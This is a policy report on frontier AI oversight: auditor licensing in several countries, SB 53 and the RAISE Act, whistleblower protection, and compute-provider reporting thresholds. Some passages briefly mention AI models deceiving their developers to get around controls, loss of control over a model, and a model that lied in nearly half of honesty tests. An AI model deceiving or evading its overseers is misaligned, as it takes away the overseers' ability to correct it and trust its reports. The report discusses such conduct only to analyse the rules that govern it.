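In China the state is closely involved in assessment at every stage. The best-known testers include the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and the China Electronics Standardization Institute, both under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Companies registering a chatbot can assess it themselves or hire an outside body, and officials can test it again.

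The 2024 technical guidance also leaves testers little freedom. Hadfield and Clark note that it requires at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second. This makes results easy to compare but gives testers little reason to develop better methods, which the market was meant to encourage.

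China can punish an auditor. PwC's mainland firm approved accounts in which Evergrande's main mainland company overstated its 2019 and 2020 revenue by 564 billion yuan, about \$78 billion. On September 13, 2024, the Ministry of Finance fined the firm 116 million yuan, suspended its business for six months and closed its Guangzhou branch. The securities regulator took another 325 million yuan in fines and confiscated fees. Dozens of clients, many state-owned, had already left.

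No American regulator has imposed a comparable suspension on a Big Four accounting firm's whole audit business, so China's power to revoke a licence is stronger than the FRONTIER Act's. But the penalty came almost three years after Evergrande defaulted, and it fell on the local firm of a foreign network. Punishing a state institute would be harder, because the ministry that backs it also promotes the AI industry and would be embarrassed too.

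### Approved security auditors in India

India already has a licensed market for cybersecurity audits. CERT-In, the government's cybersecurity agency, keeps a list of around 200 approved organisations, and the audited body usually selects and pays one of them. These firms could check how well a developer protects its model's weights, but few are likely to have tested whether a frontier model can deceive its developer or help build a weapon. No Indian law requires anyone to commission such a test.

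The Satyam case raises doubts about whether an Indian regulator could remove a bad auditor. In January 2009 the chairman of Satyam, a large software company, confessed that more than \$1 billion of its reported cash did not exist. PwC's Indian firms had audited Satyam for years and let its managers handle the letters meant to confirm its bank balances. In April 2015 a court in Hyderabad sentenced two PwC partners to seven years in prison, but a higher court suspended the sentences while they appealed.

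American regulators were the first to penalize Satyam's audit firms, PwC's Indian affiliates, which they could do because Satyam's shares also traded in New York. In April 2011 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined the firms \$6 million, and the US accounting oversight board fined them \$1.5 million. India's securities regulator did not act until January 2018, when it banned PwC's network from auditing listed Indian companies for two years. An appeals tribunal overturned the ban in September 2019, ruling that only the accountants' own professional body had the power to discipline auditors for poor work.

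Parliament had meanwhile provided for a separate authority to supervise auditors, which the government set up in October 2018. An Indian licensing scheme for AI auditors would need an equally explicit power to revoke licences, or a similar appeal could succeed against it.

### Accreditation in the Gulf

Gulf states mostly supervise assessors through accreditation, in which an official body confirms that a laboratory or certifier is competent. Saudi Arabia has the Saudi Accreditation Center, the UAE has federal and Dubai-based accreditors, and a regional centre serves several Gulf states. An accreditor could approve a company that certifies AI management systems against an international standard. But certifying good management is quite different from testing a frontier model, and it doesn't establish that a particular model is safe. Dubai also awards an AI Seal to companies that want government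 contracts, but the seal does more to identify trusted suppliers than to find dangerous abilities in models.

NMC Health, a hospital group based in Abu Dhabi, was once among the hundred largest companies listed in London. EY's British firm had audited it since 2012 when an American investment firm questioned its accounts in December 2019. By the following spring, NMC had admitted to debts of about \$6.6 billion, more than three times what it had reported, and a British court had placed it in administration.

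Most of the response came from London. The Financial Reporting Council, Britain's audit regulator, opened an investigation of EY in 2020. NMC's administrators sued the firm for about £2 billion, and the trial began in May 2025. EY denied negligence and said that NMC's managers had deceived it. The court of Abu Dhabi's financial zone supervised the rescue of the hospitals, but no UAE authority appears to have penalised EY.

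The case is therefore better evidence about British institutions than about Emirati ones. British regulators and courts were involved because NMC was listed in London, much as Satyam's New York listing gave American regulators a reason to act. G42 and Humain have no such listing. If an auditor wrongly approved one of their models, the same officials who oversee the developer would probably decide whether to punish the auditor.

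## Published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblowers

The annual audits in Illinois and in the July FRONTIER text check a developer against its own safety framework, the document it publishes to explain how it assesses and limits severe risks. California was the first state to require such a document, through SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, a year after vetoing the stricter SB 1047. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December. Both laws require a developer to publish its own rules and report certain failures, but neither specifies how safe a model must be. It is up to officials, journalists, customers and employees to react to what developers publish and report.

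*Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes from the United States, Europe and industry. All nine call for developers to write and publish a safety framework, and to assess and reduce their models' risks. More demanding ideas have done worse. For example, SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but none of the later bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan kept that requirement.

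### What California and New York require

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Frontier developer | Has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | Same |
| Large frontier developer | Annual revenue above \$500 million | Same |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
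| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services |
| Largest fine | \$1 million per violation | \$1 million, then \$3 million for later violations |
| Own whistleblower rules | Yes | No |

Only large developers have to publish a framework. It must cover the company's thresholds for catastrophic risk, its precautions, the security of its model weights, and how it decides whether to use or release a model. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days. With each new model, all frontier developers must publish a report on its intended uses and restrictions.

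Large developers in California must also send the Office of Emergency Services their assessments of catastrophic risk, as Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) explains. The assessments cover models that a company uses only internally. According to a California Legislature analysis of late changes to the bill, legislators decided to withhold the assessments from the public and have developers give the state confidential summaries. Outsiders therefore learn least about a model before its release, when the developer's own engineers may already be using it.

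Another late change narrowed the definition of a critical safety incident. In California, the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over the model counts only if it causes death or injury. The Hugging Face incident injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if its models had deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Lawyers could dispute for months whether that test was met. The July FRONTIER bill would have been clearer, because its definition included loss of control without injury, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*.

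California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, so it does little if a company is slow to notice what its models are doing. The week OpenAI took to realise that it was responsible would not have counted towards the 15 days.

The fines are small for companies of this size. California's maximum is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a large developer, after late changes cut it from \$10 million. The total could still be higher in a long case. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the June federal draft would have capped fines for a continuing violation at \$1 million a day, while the state laws don't clearly do so.

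### How little can satisfy the law

SB 53 lists the topics a framework must cover but sets no standard for how well it must cover them. Bullock gives the example of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose framework complies even though it describes the company's precautions only briefly and in general terms. California has no realistic way to make xAI match the detail that its competitors usually provide. An earlier xAI plan, from August 2025, did include numerical limits, but they were loose enough to allow the release of a model that lied in just under half the cases on a standard honesty test.

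The law gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks that promise little, because a large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework.

New York's Department of Financial Services can write rules under the RAISE Act, and those rules might raise the standard. As with Illinois, Bullock doubts that a state regulator could closely supervise Californian software companies, for constitutional and practical reasons. The July FRONTIER text would have made the new Under Secretary set minimum requirements for every framework.

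Detailed frameworks also cause disputes. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk, and the group said the company's framework required extra safeguards for models with that rating. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and that the wording had been ambiguous. An outsider could make this allegation only because OpenAI had published its rating of the model and a framework that, unlike xAI's, was fairly specific.

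### Who holds a developer to its word

Only California's attorney general can sue under SB 53. Voters elect the attorney general separately from the governor, which gives the office some independence from the politicians who court AI companies. But the office has many other duties, and its lawyers would need technical help to tell whether a developer ran the tests it promised.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has an older power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. If a developer tells customers that it tests every model for dangerous abilities and then skips the tests, the FTC can treat the statement as deceptive. The FTC would have to show that the statement was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to their choice. That may be difficult if the statement appears in a safety framework that few customers have read.

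The FTC also usually can't fine a company for its first deception. It must first obtain an order, and can then fine the company for violating it. Facebook accepted an order in 2012 over broken privacy promises and paid a \$5 billion penalty in 2019 for violating it.

In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported that the FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and Axios reported later that month that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Subpoenas let the FTC compare a company's public statements with its internal records, which people who read only the company's framework cannot do. However, since *Trump v. Slaughter* the president can dismiss the commissioners who run such an investigation. A company that has quarrelled with the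 administration therefore has reason to wonder about the motives behind one.

American journalists can do some of the same work. The First Amendment makes it very hard to stop a newspaper from printing a leaked document. A well-known company that sues for libel generally has to prove that the report was false and that the journalist knew this or recklessly ignored the truth. But journalists, like the attorney general, depend on somebody inside the company to tell them what happened.

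### Why one state can legislate for the industry

A US state can regulate companies that operate within its borders, often with effects far beyond them. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a Californian ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all of that pork came from farms in other states. California has even more power over AI developers, because many of the leading ones have their headquarters there. Its courts can easily reach their executives, and its labour law protects many of the people who test the models.

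New York has fewer developers but many customers. The RAISE Act covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state, according to IRMI, an insurance publisher. The statute, as reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, also bars a large developer from operating a frontier model in New York without filing a current disclosure statement that identifies its owners. A developer could escape these duties by leaving New York, but it would lose the country's largest banks as customers.

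Supporters of preemption argue that fifty legislatures could produce fifty different sets of rules. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, presents a single national standard as the way to prevent this. The worry has some basis, but the three state laws on frontier models are very similar, and a developer can meet both incident deadlines by always reporting within 72 hours, or within 24 when lives are in imminent danger. CSIS instead sees the states as places to try out rules that Congress can then copy.

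In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, but Obernolte and Trahan's June 2026 draft would have suspended for three years any state law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. Bullock objected that no earlier preemption statute had used that phrase, so nobody could predict how judges would read it. He was willing to trade the state laws on frontier models for good federal rules on the same subjects, but not to give up every other state law on AI development as well.

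The July FRONTIER bill came close to that exchange. It would have barred states from imposing their own duties on transparency, audits or incident reports for catastrophic risk, and its sponsors' summary listed SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as targets. It would have left in place general laws, rules to protect children and rules on how people use AI. State attorneys general could have opted in to receive the federal reports and sue for the federal fines.

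Trahan later reversed this part of the bill. She released a summary of a new version on November 19, according to Targeted News Service. Like its two rivals, it leaves stronger state laws in force, which Hashim and colleagues called "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". One reason is probably that Obernolte, whose support had depended on preemption, is no longer a formal sponsor. Democrats will also control Congress from January and have less need to offer preemption in exchange for Republican support. If such a bill became law, the federal rules would be a minimum, and California could continue to add to them.

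### An employee who sees a broken promise

Suppose a large developer in San Francisco promises in its framework that no employee will use a new model until a safety team has tested whether it can carry out cyberattacks. An engineer on that team discovers that an executive has let several hundred employees use the model before the tests are finished. Nothing has gone wrong yet, so there is no incident to report, and the decision does not appear in the company's public documents.

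A whistleblower could first lose her job. Employment in every US state except Montana is "at will" by default, meaning that an employer can dismiss someone without giving a reason. A dismissal is unlawful only if a statute or court has forbidden the real reason for it, such as race or, in some circumstances, reporting a crime.

A whistleblower may also have a lot of money at stake, because AI companies pay much of their staff's salary in shares. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI's exit papers let it cancel the shares of departing employees who would not sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, expected to lose about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI withdrew the terms within days and said that it had never cancelled anyone's shares.

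SB 53 would protect the engineer fairly well. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and bars the company from enforcing any contract that would stop them from reporting a violation of the law. She could report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to investigate. If the company dismissed her and she showed that her report had contributed to the decision, it would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send anyone who files a complaint monthly updates on what they have done about it.

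The whistleblower rules in California's SB 53 don't protect a safety employee who goes to a newspaper. They also don't cover contractors, who do some of the industry's testing. Legislators removed contractors from the bill at a late stage. Employees who don't work on safety must rely on an older state statute that protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the authorities. That statute should apply here, because SB 53 makes it unlawful for a large developer to ignore its own framework.

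The engineer would have less protection under a vaguer framework. If the company had promised only to "consider" cyber risks before using a model, the executive might not have broken the law. SB 53 would then protect the engineer only if she reasonably believed that the company's conduct posed a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. That is harder to show before the tests are finished. A framework like xAI's can therefore leave employees less protected as well as the public less informed.

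Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but Congress has not passed it. Bullock calls it the "gold standard" because it would protect people who tell the government about a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. He thinks this matters a great deal for frontier AI because developers could create serious dangers legally. Under the bill, an employee who suffered retaliation could seek reinstatement and double back pay, and a contract signed in advance could not waive those rights.

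Other federal bills offer less. The June draft protected only people who reported violations of federal law. Bullock considers this protection nearly worthless because state laws already cover those people. The July FRONTIER bill dropped it. Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report a violation.

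In October 2026 three members of the House introduced a bill to protect and reward people who take evidence to the FTC. Trahan argued that employees who do so today "take the risk alone" (Office of Rep. Jan Schakowsky, *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers*, 2026). Her claim is too strong for the engineer, because SB 53 already covers reports to federal authorities, but it is more accurate for someone in a state without such a law.

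New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower protection, as CSIS notes, but since 2022 the state's general labour law has protected employees and many contractors who report a suspected violation or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. That law already does for every industry much of what Grassley's bill would do for AI.

### The same complaint outside the United States

Now move the developer, the engineer and the broken promise to each of the other places.

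| Jurisdiction | Where she could report it | Protection for her job | Main legal risk if she goes to the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | The AI Office or a national authority | Strong, if she reports a breach of EU law | Losing that protection |
| China | The Cyberspace Administration or another ministry | General labour law | Prosecution over state or trade secrets |
| India | An audit committee, if the company must have one | Weak in a private start-up | A lawsuit, or prosecution for defamation |
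| UAE and Saudi Arabia | The company, or officials close to its owners | Limited, and she may lose her right to stay | Prosecution for defamation or cybercrime |

### The EU's Code of Practice and Whistleblower Directive

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is the nearest European equivalent to SB 53. Providers of the riskiest models who sign its safety chapter commit to writing a safety framework, following it and reporting on each model before release. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. CSIS finds that the EU's rules cover more models than any American state law and a wider range of harms, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

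Under the code, most of this information goes to the AI Office instead of the public. The office gets the full framework and model report, while the company publishes a summary only if that helps reduce systemic risk. A European journalist may therefore have less to check than a Californian one, but the regulator has more. The deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. The Hugging Face incident might have fallen under the five-day rule.

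If the engineer works in Paris for a developer that signed the code, the broken promise is not automatically illegal, because the code is voluntary. But the AI Act requires providers of these models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a company that ignores its own framework will find it harder to show that it complies. The AI Office could then investigate and impose sanctions.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects an employee who reports her company if she has reasonable grounds to believe that it has breached the AI Act. The AI Office opened an online channel for such reports in November 2025, and the directive has covered them since August 2, 2026. She doesn't have to complain to her employer first. If the company punishes her, it must prove that it had another reason, and a non-disclosure agreement can't remove her rights. The directive gives the same protection to contractors,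 job applicants and former employees, so it covers more people than SB 53.

Unlike SB 53, the directive also protects some disclosures to the press. The engineer must normally report to the authorities first and wait up to three months, or six in some cases. She can go public at once if she reasonably believes that the public is in imminent danger or that the authorities would suppress the report.

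The directive is harder to apply to a danger that breaks no law. It covers acts that defeat the purpose of EU rules as well as plain breaches, but not a risk that the AI Act doesn't address at all. Member states were also slow to put the directive into national law, and in March 2025 the Court of Justice ordered Germany and four others to pay financial penalties for the delay.

Geography limits the directive more than its wording does. Most people who could see an American developer ignore its framework are based in the United States. A French court can't reinstate an engineer in San Francisco, so the AI Office would depend on Californian law to protect some of its best potential informants.

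### Chinese commitments and state secrets

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek, signed voluntary safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance with close links to the government. They promised to test their models for risks, protect data and be more open about what their models can do. No Chinese law requires companies to publish a full framework for catastrophic risks or imposes fines for ignoring one.

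The Chinese state has less need for published safety plans, because it can get the information directly. Companies submit security assessments before they offer a chatbot to the public. Under rules in force since November 2025, most companies that run computer networks must report a serious cybersecurity incident to officials within four hours, far sooner than New York or California requires. Officials then decide whether the public learns of the incident.

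On paper, the engineer in Beijing has better protection against dismissal than an American who isn't covered by a whistleblower statute. Chinese employers can dismiss an employee only for a reason listed in the labour contract law, and an employee dismissed unlawfully is entitled to reinstatement or double severance pay. In 2019 the State Council also told officials to reward and protect insiders who report serious violations or major hidden risks. The mention of risks could cover a danger that breaks no law, as Grassley's bill would. But the State Council's instruction is guidance for officials and doesn't give employees a right to sue.

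In China, a whistleblower's complaint to the Cyberspace Administration could work quickly if the government shared her concern, but if the government wanted the model finished quickly, she would have nowhere else to report it. The Party controls the domestic press, and giving documents to a foreign journalist could be a serious crime. China widened its state secrets law in 2024, and officials can decide during an investigation that material was secret. Passing state secrets abroad carries up to life in prison, or the death penalty if the harm is especially grave.

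The case of Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, shows the risk of warning even a small group. On December 30, 2019, he told fellow doctors in a private chat about patients with a dangerous new infection. Police summoned him days later and made him sign a statement that he had spread false information. He died of Covid-19 in February 2020. After an investigation by the central government, the police withdrew the reprimand and apologised to his family, too late for his warning to be useful.

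### India's dormant whistleblower act

India has no equivalent of SB 53, although the government's AI guidelines propose a national database of AI incidents. At an international AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, American and Indian companies promised to share data on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages. These promises concern access and usefulness more than catastrophic risk. Companies must, however, report cyber incidents to CERT-In, India's cybersecurity agency, within six hours.

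The murder of Satyendra Dubey led to India's whistleblower law. Dubey, an engineer on a national highway project, wrote to the prime minister's office about corruption and asked it to keep his name secret. Officials circulated the letter with his name attached, and in November 2003 he was shot dead. Parliament passed the Whistle Blowers Protection Act in 2014, but more than a decade later the government still had not brought it into force. Even in force, the act would not protect an engineer who reported a private AI company, because it covers only complaints about public servants.

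She would have to rely on company law. The Companies Act of 2013 requires listed companies, and others that take public deposits or borrow heavily from banks, to set up a channel for staff to report concerns, with access to the head of the board's audit committee. These reports can prompt an investigation. In 2019 anonymous employees of Infosys, a large software company, accused its managers of improper accounting. Its shares fell by about 16% in a day when the complaint became public. The audit committee investigated and cleared the managers.

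India's best-known model developers are mostly young private companies, and many of them probably don't have to set up a whistleblowing channel. The securities regulator offers informants up to 100 million rupees, about \$1.2 million, but only for evidence of insider trading. A start-up could therefore use the notice clause in an engineer's contract to dismiss her for reporting a safety problem, and her best chance of compensation would be a slow lawsuit.

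India has many independent news outlets, and its courts sometimes protect them. But the company could sue the engineer for breach of confidence or file a criminal complaint for defamation, which carries up to two years in prison. Truth is a defence to the criminal charge only if publication was also for the public good. She would have a reasonable argument that it was, but the case might take years.

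### G42's framework and Gulf residence permits

G42, an Abu Dhabi company, signed the frontier safety commitments that governments and developers agreed in Seoul in May 2024, and published its own framework in February 2025. The framework covers biological weapons and cyberattacks, sets capability levels at which stronger safeguards apply, and creates a governance board to investigate suspected breaches. Judging by Bullock's description of xAI's framework, G42's is more specific, so companies operating under vague laws do not always make the vaguest promises.

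No law in the UAE punishes G42 for ignoring the framework, and the board reports serious breaches to the company's own executives. Foreign partners are a partial substitute for a regulator. Microsoft invested \$1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, under an agreement that included commitments on security and responsible use. Microsoft might care more about a breach of those commitments than any Emirati agency would, but someone would have to inform it of the breach.

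Telling Microsoft would be riskier for the engineer personally in the UAE than in California. Around nine in ten UAE residents are foreigners, and most of those who work need an employer to sponsor their residence permit. If she were dismissed, she would usually have one to six months to find another job or leave the country. Senior researchers often have ten-year "golden" visas that don't depend on an employer, so they could speak more safely than junior colleagues, but a visa would not protect them from prosecution.

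Emirati labour law forbids employers from dismissing workers for making a serious complaint to the labour ministry, but compensation is limited to three months' pay. The ministry also deals with wages and working conditions, not AI. Companies registered in Abu Dhabi's financial zone have stronger duties under whistleblower rules that took full effect in 2025. Those rules mainly cover financial crime and breaches of the zone's own laws, so a report that a company had broken its AI safety framework would probably not qualify.

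A whistleblower in the UAE who goes public could be imprisoned. The country's cybercrime law punishes online insults and defamation with imprisonment or a fine of 250,000 to 500,000 dirhams (roughly \$68,000 to \$136,000). Spreading false news that contradicts official statements carries at least a year in prison. Even an accurate post about an executive's decision could lead to a criminal complaint.

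Saudi Arabia has a similar cybercrime law, which punishes online defamation with up to a year in prison. It also adopted a statute in 2024 to protect people who report crimes. But breaking a voluntary framework isn't a crime, so the engineer at Humain would have to persuade officials to act on a danger that no Saudi law addresses, at a company chaired by the crown prince.

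## Reporting by the companies that rent out computing power

A developer can keep its safety tests secret, but it needs thousands of chips running for weeks or months to train a frontier model. If the developer rents the chips, their owner bills it and knows roughly how much computing power it has used. Several American proposals would require the owner to identify the customer and report very large training runs to the government.

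The idea comes from banking rules that require American banks to identify their customers, including the people behind a company's account, and report suspicious transactions to the Treasury. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed similar know-your-customer checks for companies that rent out computing power. A provider would verify who owns and controls the customer, ask what the computing power is for, and report customers that match high-risk profiles set by the government. Egan and Heim see an advantage over limits on chip exports, because a provider can cut off a customer during a training run, while a chip can't be recalled after it has left the country.

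*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what a provider could learn without reading the customer's code or data. Billing records show how many chips a customer had and for how long. The way the chips exchange data helps distinguish training a model from running a finished one. But a provider can't yet confirm that a developer ran a particular safety test unless the developer gives it access to the model. The provider could therefore tell a government that a large training run was under way, but not whether the model was dangerous.

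### How large a run of 10^26 operations is

The Nvidia H100, a chip widely used in 2023 and 2024, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, one chip performs about 3.5 × 10^21 operations, so a training run of 10^26 operations would need roughly 29,000 chips for that long. The hypothetical model in the emergency order example, at 3 × 10^26 operations, would need about 87,000.

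These numbers depend heavily on the speed of the chip. Heim and colleagues estimated that a run of 10^26 operations would need 60,000 H100s for 90 days, which implies about half the useful speed assumed here. A newer chip 2.5 times as fast would reduce the number of chips needed from 29,000 to fewer than 12,000.

Reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 takes a tenth of the computing power, so 2,900 chips could do it in 100 days, or 29,000 in ten. The threshold also covers many more models, and by June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 above it.

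Even the EU's lower threshold misses some capable models. V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, competed with leading American models of the time but used about a third of the threshold's training compute. Training compute is usually estimated as six times the number of parameters a model uses for each piece of text, times the number of pieces in its training data. For V3, that is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

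Developers can also improve a model's results after training by using more computing power on each answer. Ansari (2026) suggests in *Beyond Training* that an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in one design might take only 10^24 in a design that uses more computing power per answer. A provider watching for large training runs would see only a small run, followed by heavy but ordinary use.

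A customer could also split its run between providers. If it rented the 29,000 chips from ten companies, each would see a customer using 2,900. When banks began reporting cash transactions above \$10,000, some customers similarly divided their deposits into smaller amounts. Egan and Heim want providers to share information about customers, although antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell each other. But a training run is harder to split than a deposit, because the chips have to keep exchanging data. Providers already meter the data that enters and leaves their clusters, so they might notice a split run.

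### What SB 1047 required of data centre operators

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) nearly put such checks into law. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill, most of which applied to developers. They would have needed a written safety protocol, the ability to shut a model down, and, from 2026, an annual outside audit. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for later violations.

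A separate section applied to operators of large computing clusters. When a customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, the operator had to record the customer's identity, business purpose and means of payment, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. The operator also had to log the customer's internet addresses and times of access, keep the records for seven years, and be able to shut down the customer's computing resources promptly.

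But the operator didn't have to report the run. It had to hand over its records only if the attorney general asked for them, so officials would have needed some other reason to suspect a run was taking place.

The bill's numbers left another gap. It defined a computing cluster as linked machines with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations a second. An H100's maximum is about 10^15 in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so 29,000 of them reach only 2.9 × 10^19. A customer could have rented them for 100 days and trained a covered model, and the operator would have had no duty to identify the customer. The attorney general might have argued that the definition did not exclude less precise arithmetic, at which the chips are faster.

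The bill also covered a newly trained model only if the computing power cost more than \$100 million at market prices. A training run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours on H100s, which would cost around \$174 million at \$2.50 an hour. If the price fell below \$1.44 an hour, the bill would no longer cover a model trained with the same run, even if it was just as dangerous.

The fine for an operator's first violation would have been at most \$50,000, about 0.03% of what this customer would pay. The history of banking suggests that this would have been too small. Egan and Heim write that American regulators did not enforce the reporting rules for banks between 1972 and 1985, and that few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston paid a \$500,000 penalty.

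Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He objected to its focus on the largest and most expensive models, which he thought could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. Yet SB 53 also relies on a threshold of 10^26 operations. SB 53 kept SB 1047's plan for a public computing cluster but dropped the duties on operators of private clusters.

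### Federal attempts

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report any computing cluster above 10^20 operations a second. It also directed the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained very large models. The department proposed detailed rules in January 2024, which, according to the law firm Blank Rome, would also have required cloud companies and their foreign resellers to run programmes to identify their customers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That March, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, still listed the rules as a proposal.

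The order treated American customers differently. A developer had to report its own large training runs, but its cloud provider did not have to confirm them. Heim and colleagues wanted providers to keep records on domestic customers too, so that officials could compare those records with the developers' reports.

The 2024 framework by Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King would have made that comparison possible. In the text published by Senator Reed's office (2024), the senators proposed that companies that sell or rent large amounts of AI hardware vet their customers and report large purchases or usage to a federal oversight body. They suggested four options for that body, including the Commerce and Energy Departments. The senators set no penalty for a provider that failed to report, as Narayanan and colleagues point out.

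In December 2024 the four senators and Maggie Hassan turned the framework into a bill. It would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Hassan's office. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in early January, and Romney retired.

Later proposals went further. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would bar providers from supplying large amounts of computing power to anyone they had not verified. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants to require a licence for every cloud company and data centre operating above 10^17 operations a second. About 100 H100 chips would reach that threshold, which is a thousandth of SB 1047's figure for a cluster.

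The rule that did take effect, on November 19, 2026, requires a supplier to get a licence for advanced chips if it knows that they will go to a data centre providing significant computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. It fills part of the gap left by a Biden-era rule on chip exports, which the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would drop. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* observed that, without the Biden-era rule, no American export control would restrict renting out computing power.

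Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure used in export law. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s. That many would need just over a year to reach the EU's threshold and more than ten years to reach 10^26. Data centre operators around the world therefore have a reason to find out who owns even fairly small customers. But the rule doesn't require them to report an American company's training run, however large.

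### Developers with their own data centres

All these schemes work best if a few private companies, separate from both the developers and the government, own the computing power. There is no outside provider to report a company that trains a model on its own chips, and a government that owns the chips would receive reports from its own staff.

In the United States, the owners of large AI clusters are mostly private companies, but many of them also develop AI models. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that companies held about 80% of the computing power in the large AI clusters it had identified worldwide, up from 40% in 2019. Google trains its models on its own chips in its own data centres, and Meta and xAI have built their own large clusters. xAI's Colossus in Memphis had about 200,000 chips by mid-2025. If each ran at the speed of an H100, they could complete a training run of 10^26 operations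 in about two weeks.

SB 1047's duties on operators applied only when a "customer" used a cluster, so they would not have covered xAI's training on its own Colossus cluster. Egan and Heim left in-house computing for further research. Heim and colleagues argue that a developer should not escape the rules by calling its use internal. A legislature could write that into law, but the government would still learn about a training run only from the developer.

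OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power, often from companies with a stake in their success. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after a restructuring in October 2025. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, and Amazon built a cluster of nearly 500,000 of its own chips for Anthropic to use. In 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy about \$300 billion of computing power from Oracle over five years. Oracle can measure what OpenAI uses, but it would be reporting on a customer that provides a large part of its expected income, a conflict of interest much like that of an auditor with only one or two clients.

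Identity checks add little in these cases, because the government already knows who OpenAI and Anthropic are. The provider's records would still help verify when a developer started a training run and how large it was. Identity checks matter more when an unknown company suddenly asks for 29,000 chips, but frontier models are probably built this way less often.

### Large clusters in other countries

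The next table shows how long some of the computing power outside the United States would take to reach each threshold.

| Computing power | Chips | Owner | Days to 10^25 | Days to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER, Germany | 24,000 | European public body | 12 | 121 |
| One planned EU gigafactory | 100,000 | Companies, with public funding | 3 | 29 |
| China Mobile's centre in Hohhot | About 20,000 | Chinese state telecoms company | 43 | 432 |
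| Sarvam's allocation, India | 4,096 | Private cloud companies | 71 | 706 |
| G42's first large US chip approval | Up to 35,000 | State-linked company | 8 | 83 |

The calculations assume 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, except for Hohhot, where they use 40% of the centre's stated peak of 6.7 × 10^18 operations a second. G42's chips are much faster than an H100, so its real times would be shorter. Each row also assumes that one customer could use all the chips at once, which would rarely be possible on a shared public supercomputer.

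### American clouds and public supercomputers in the EU

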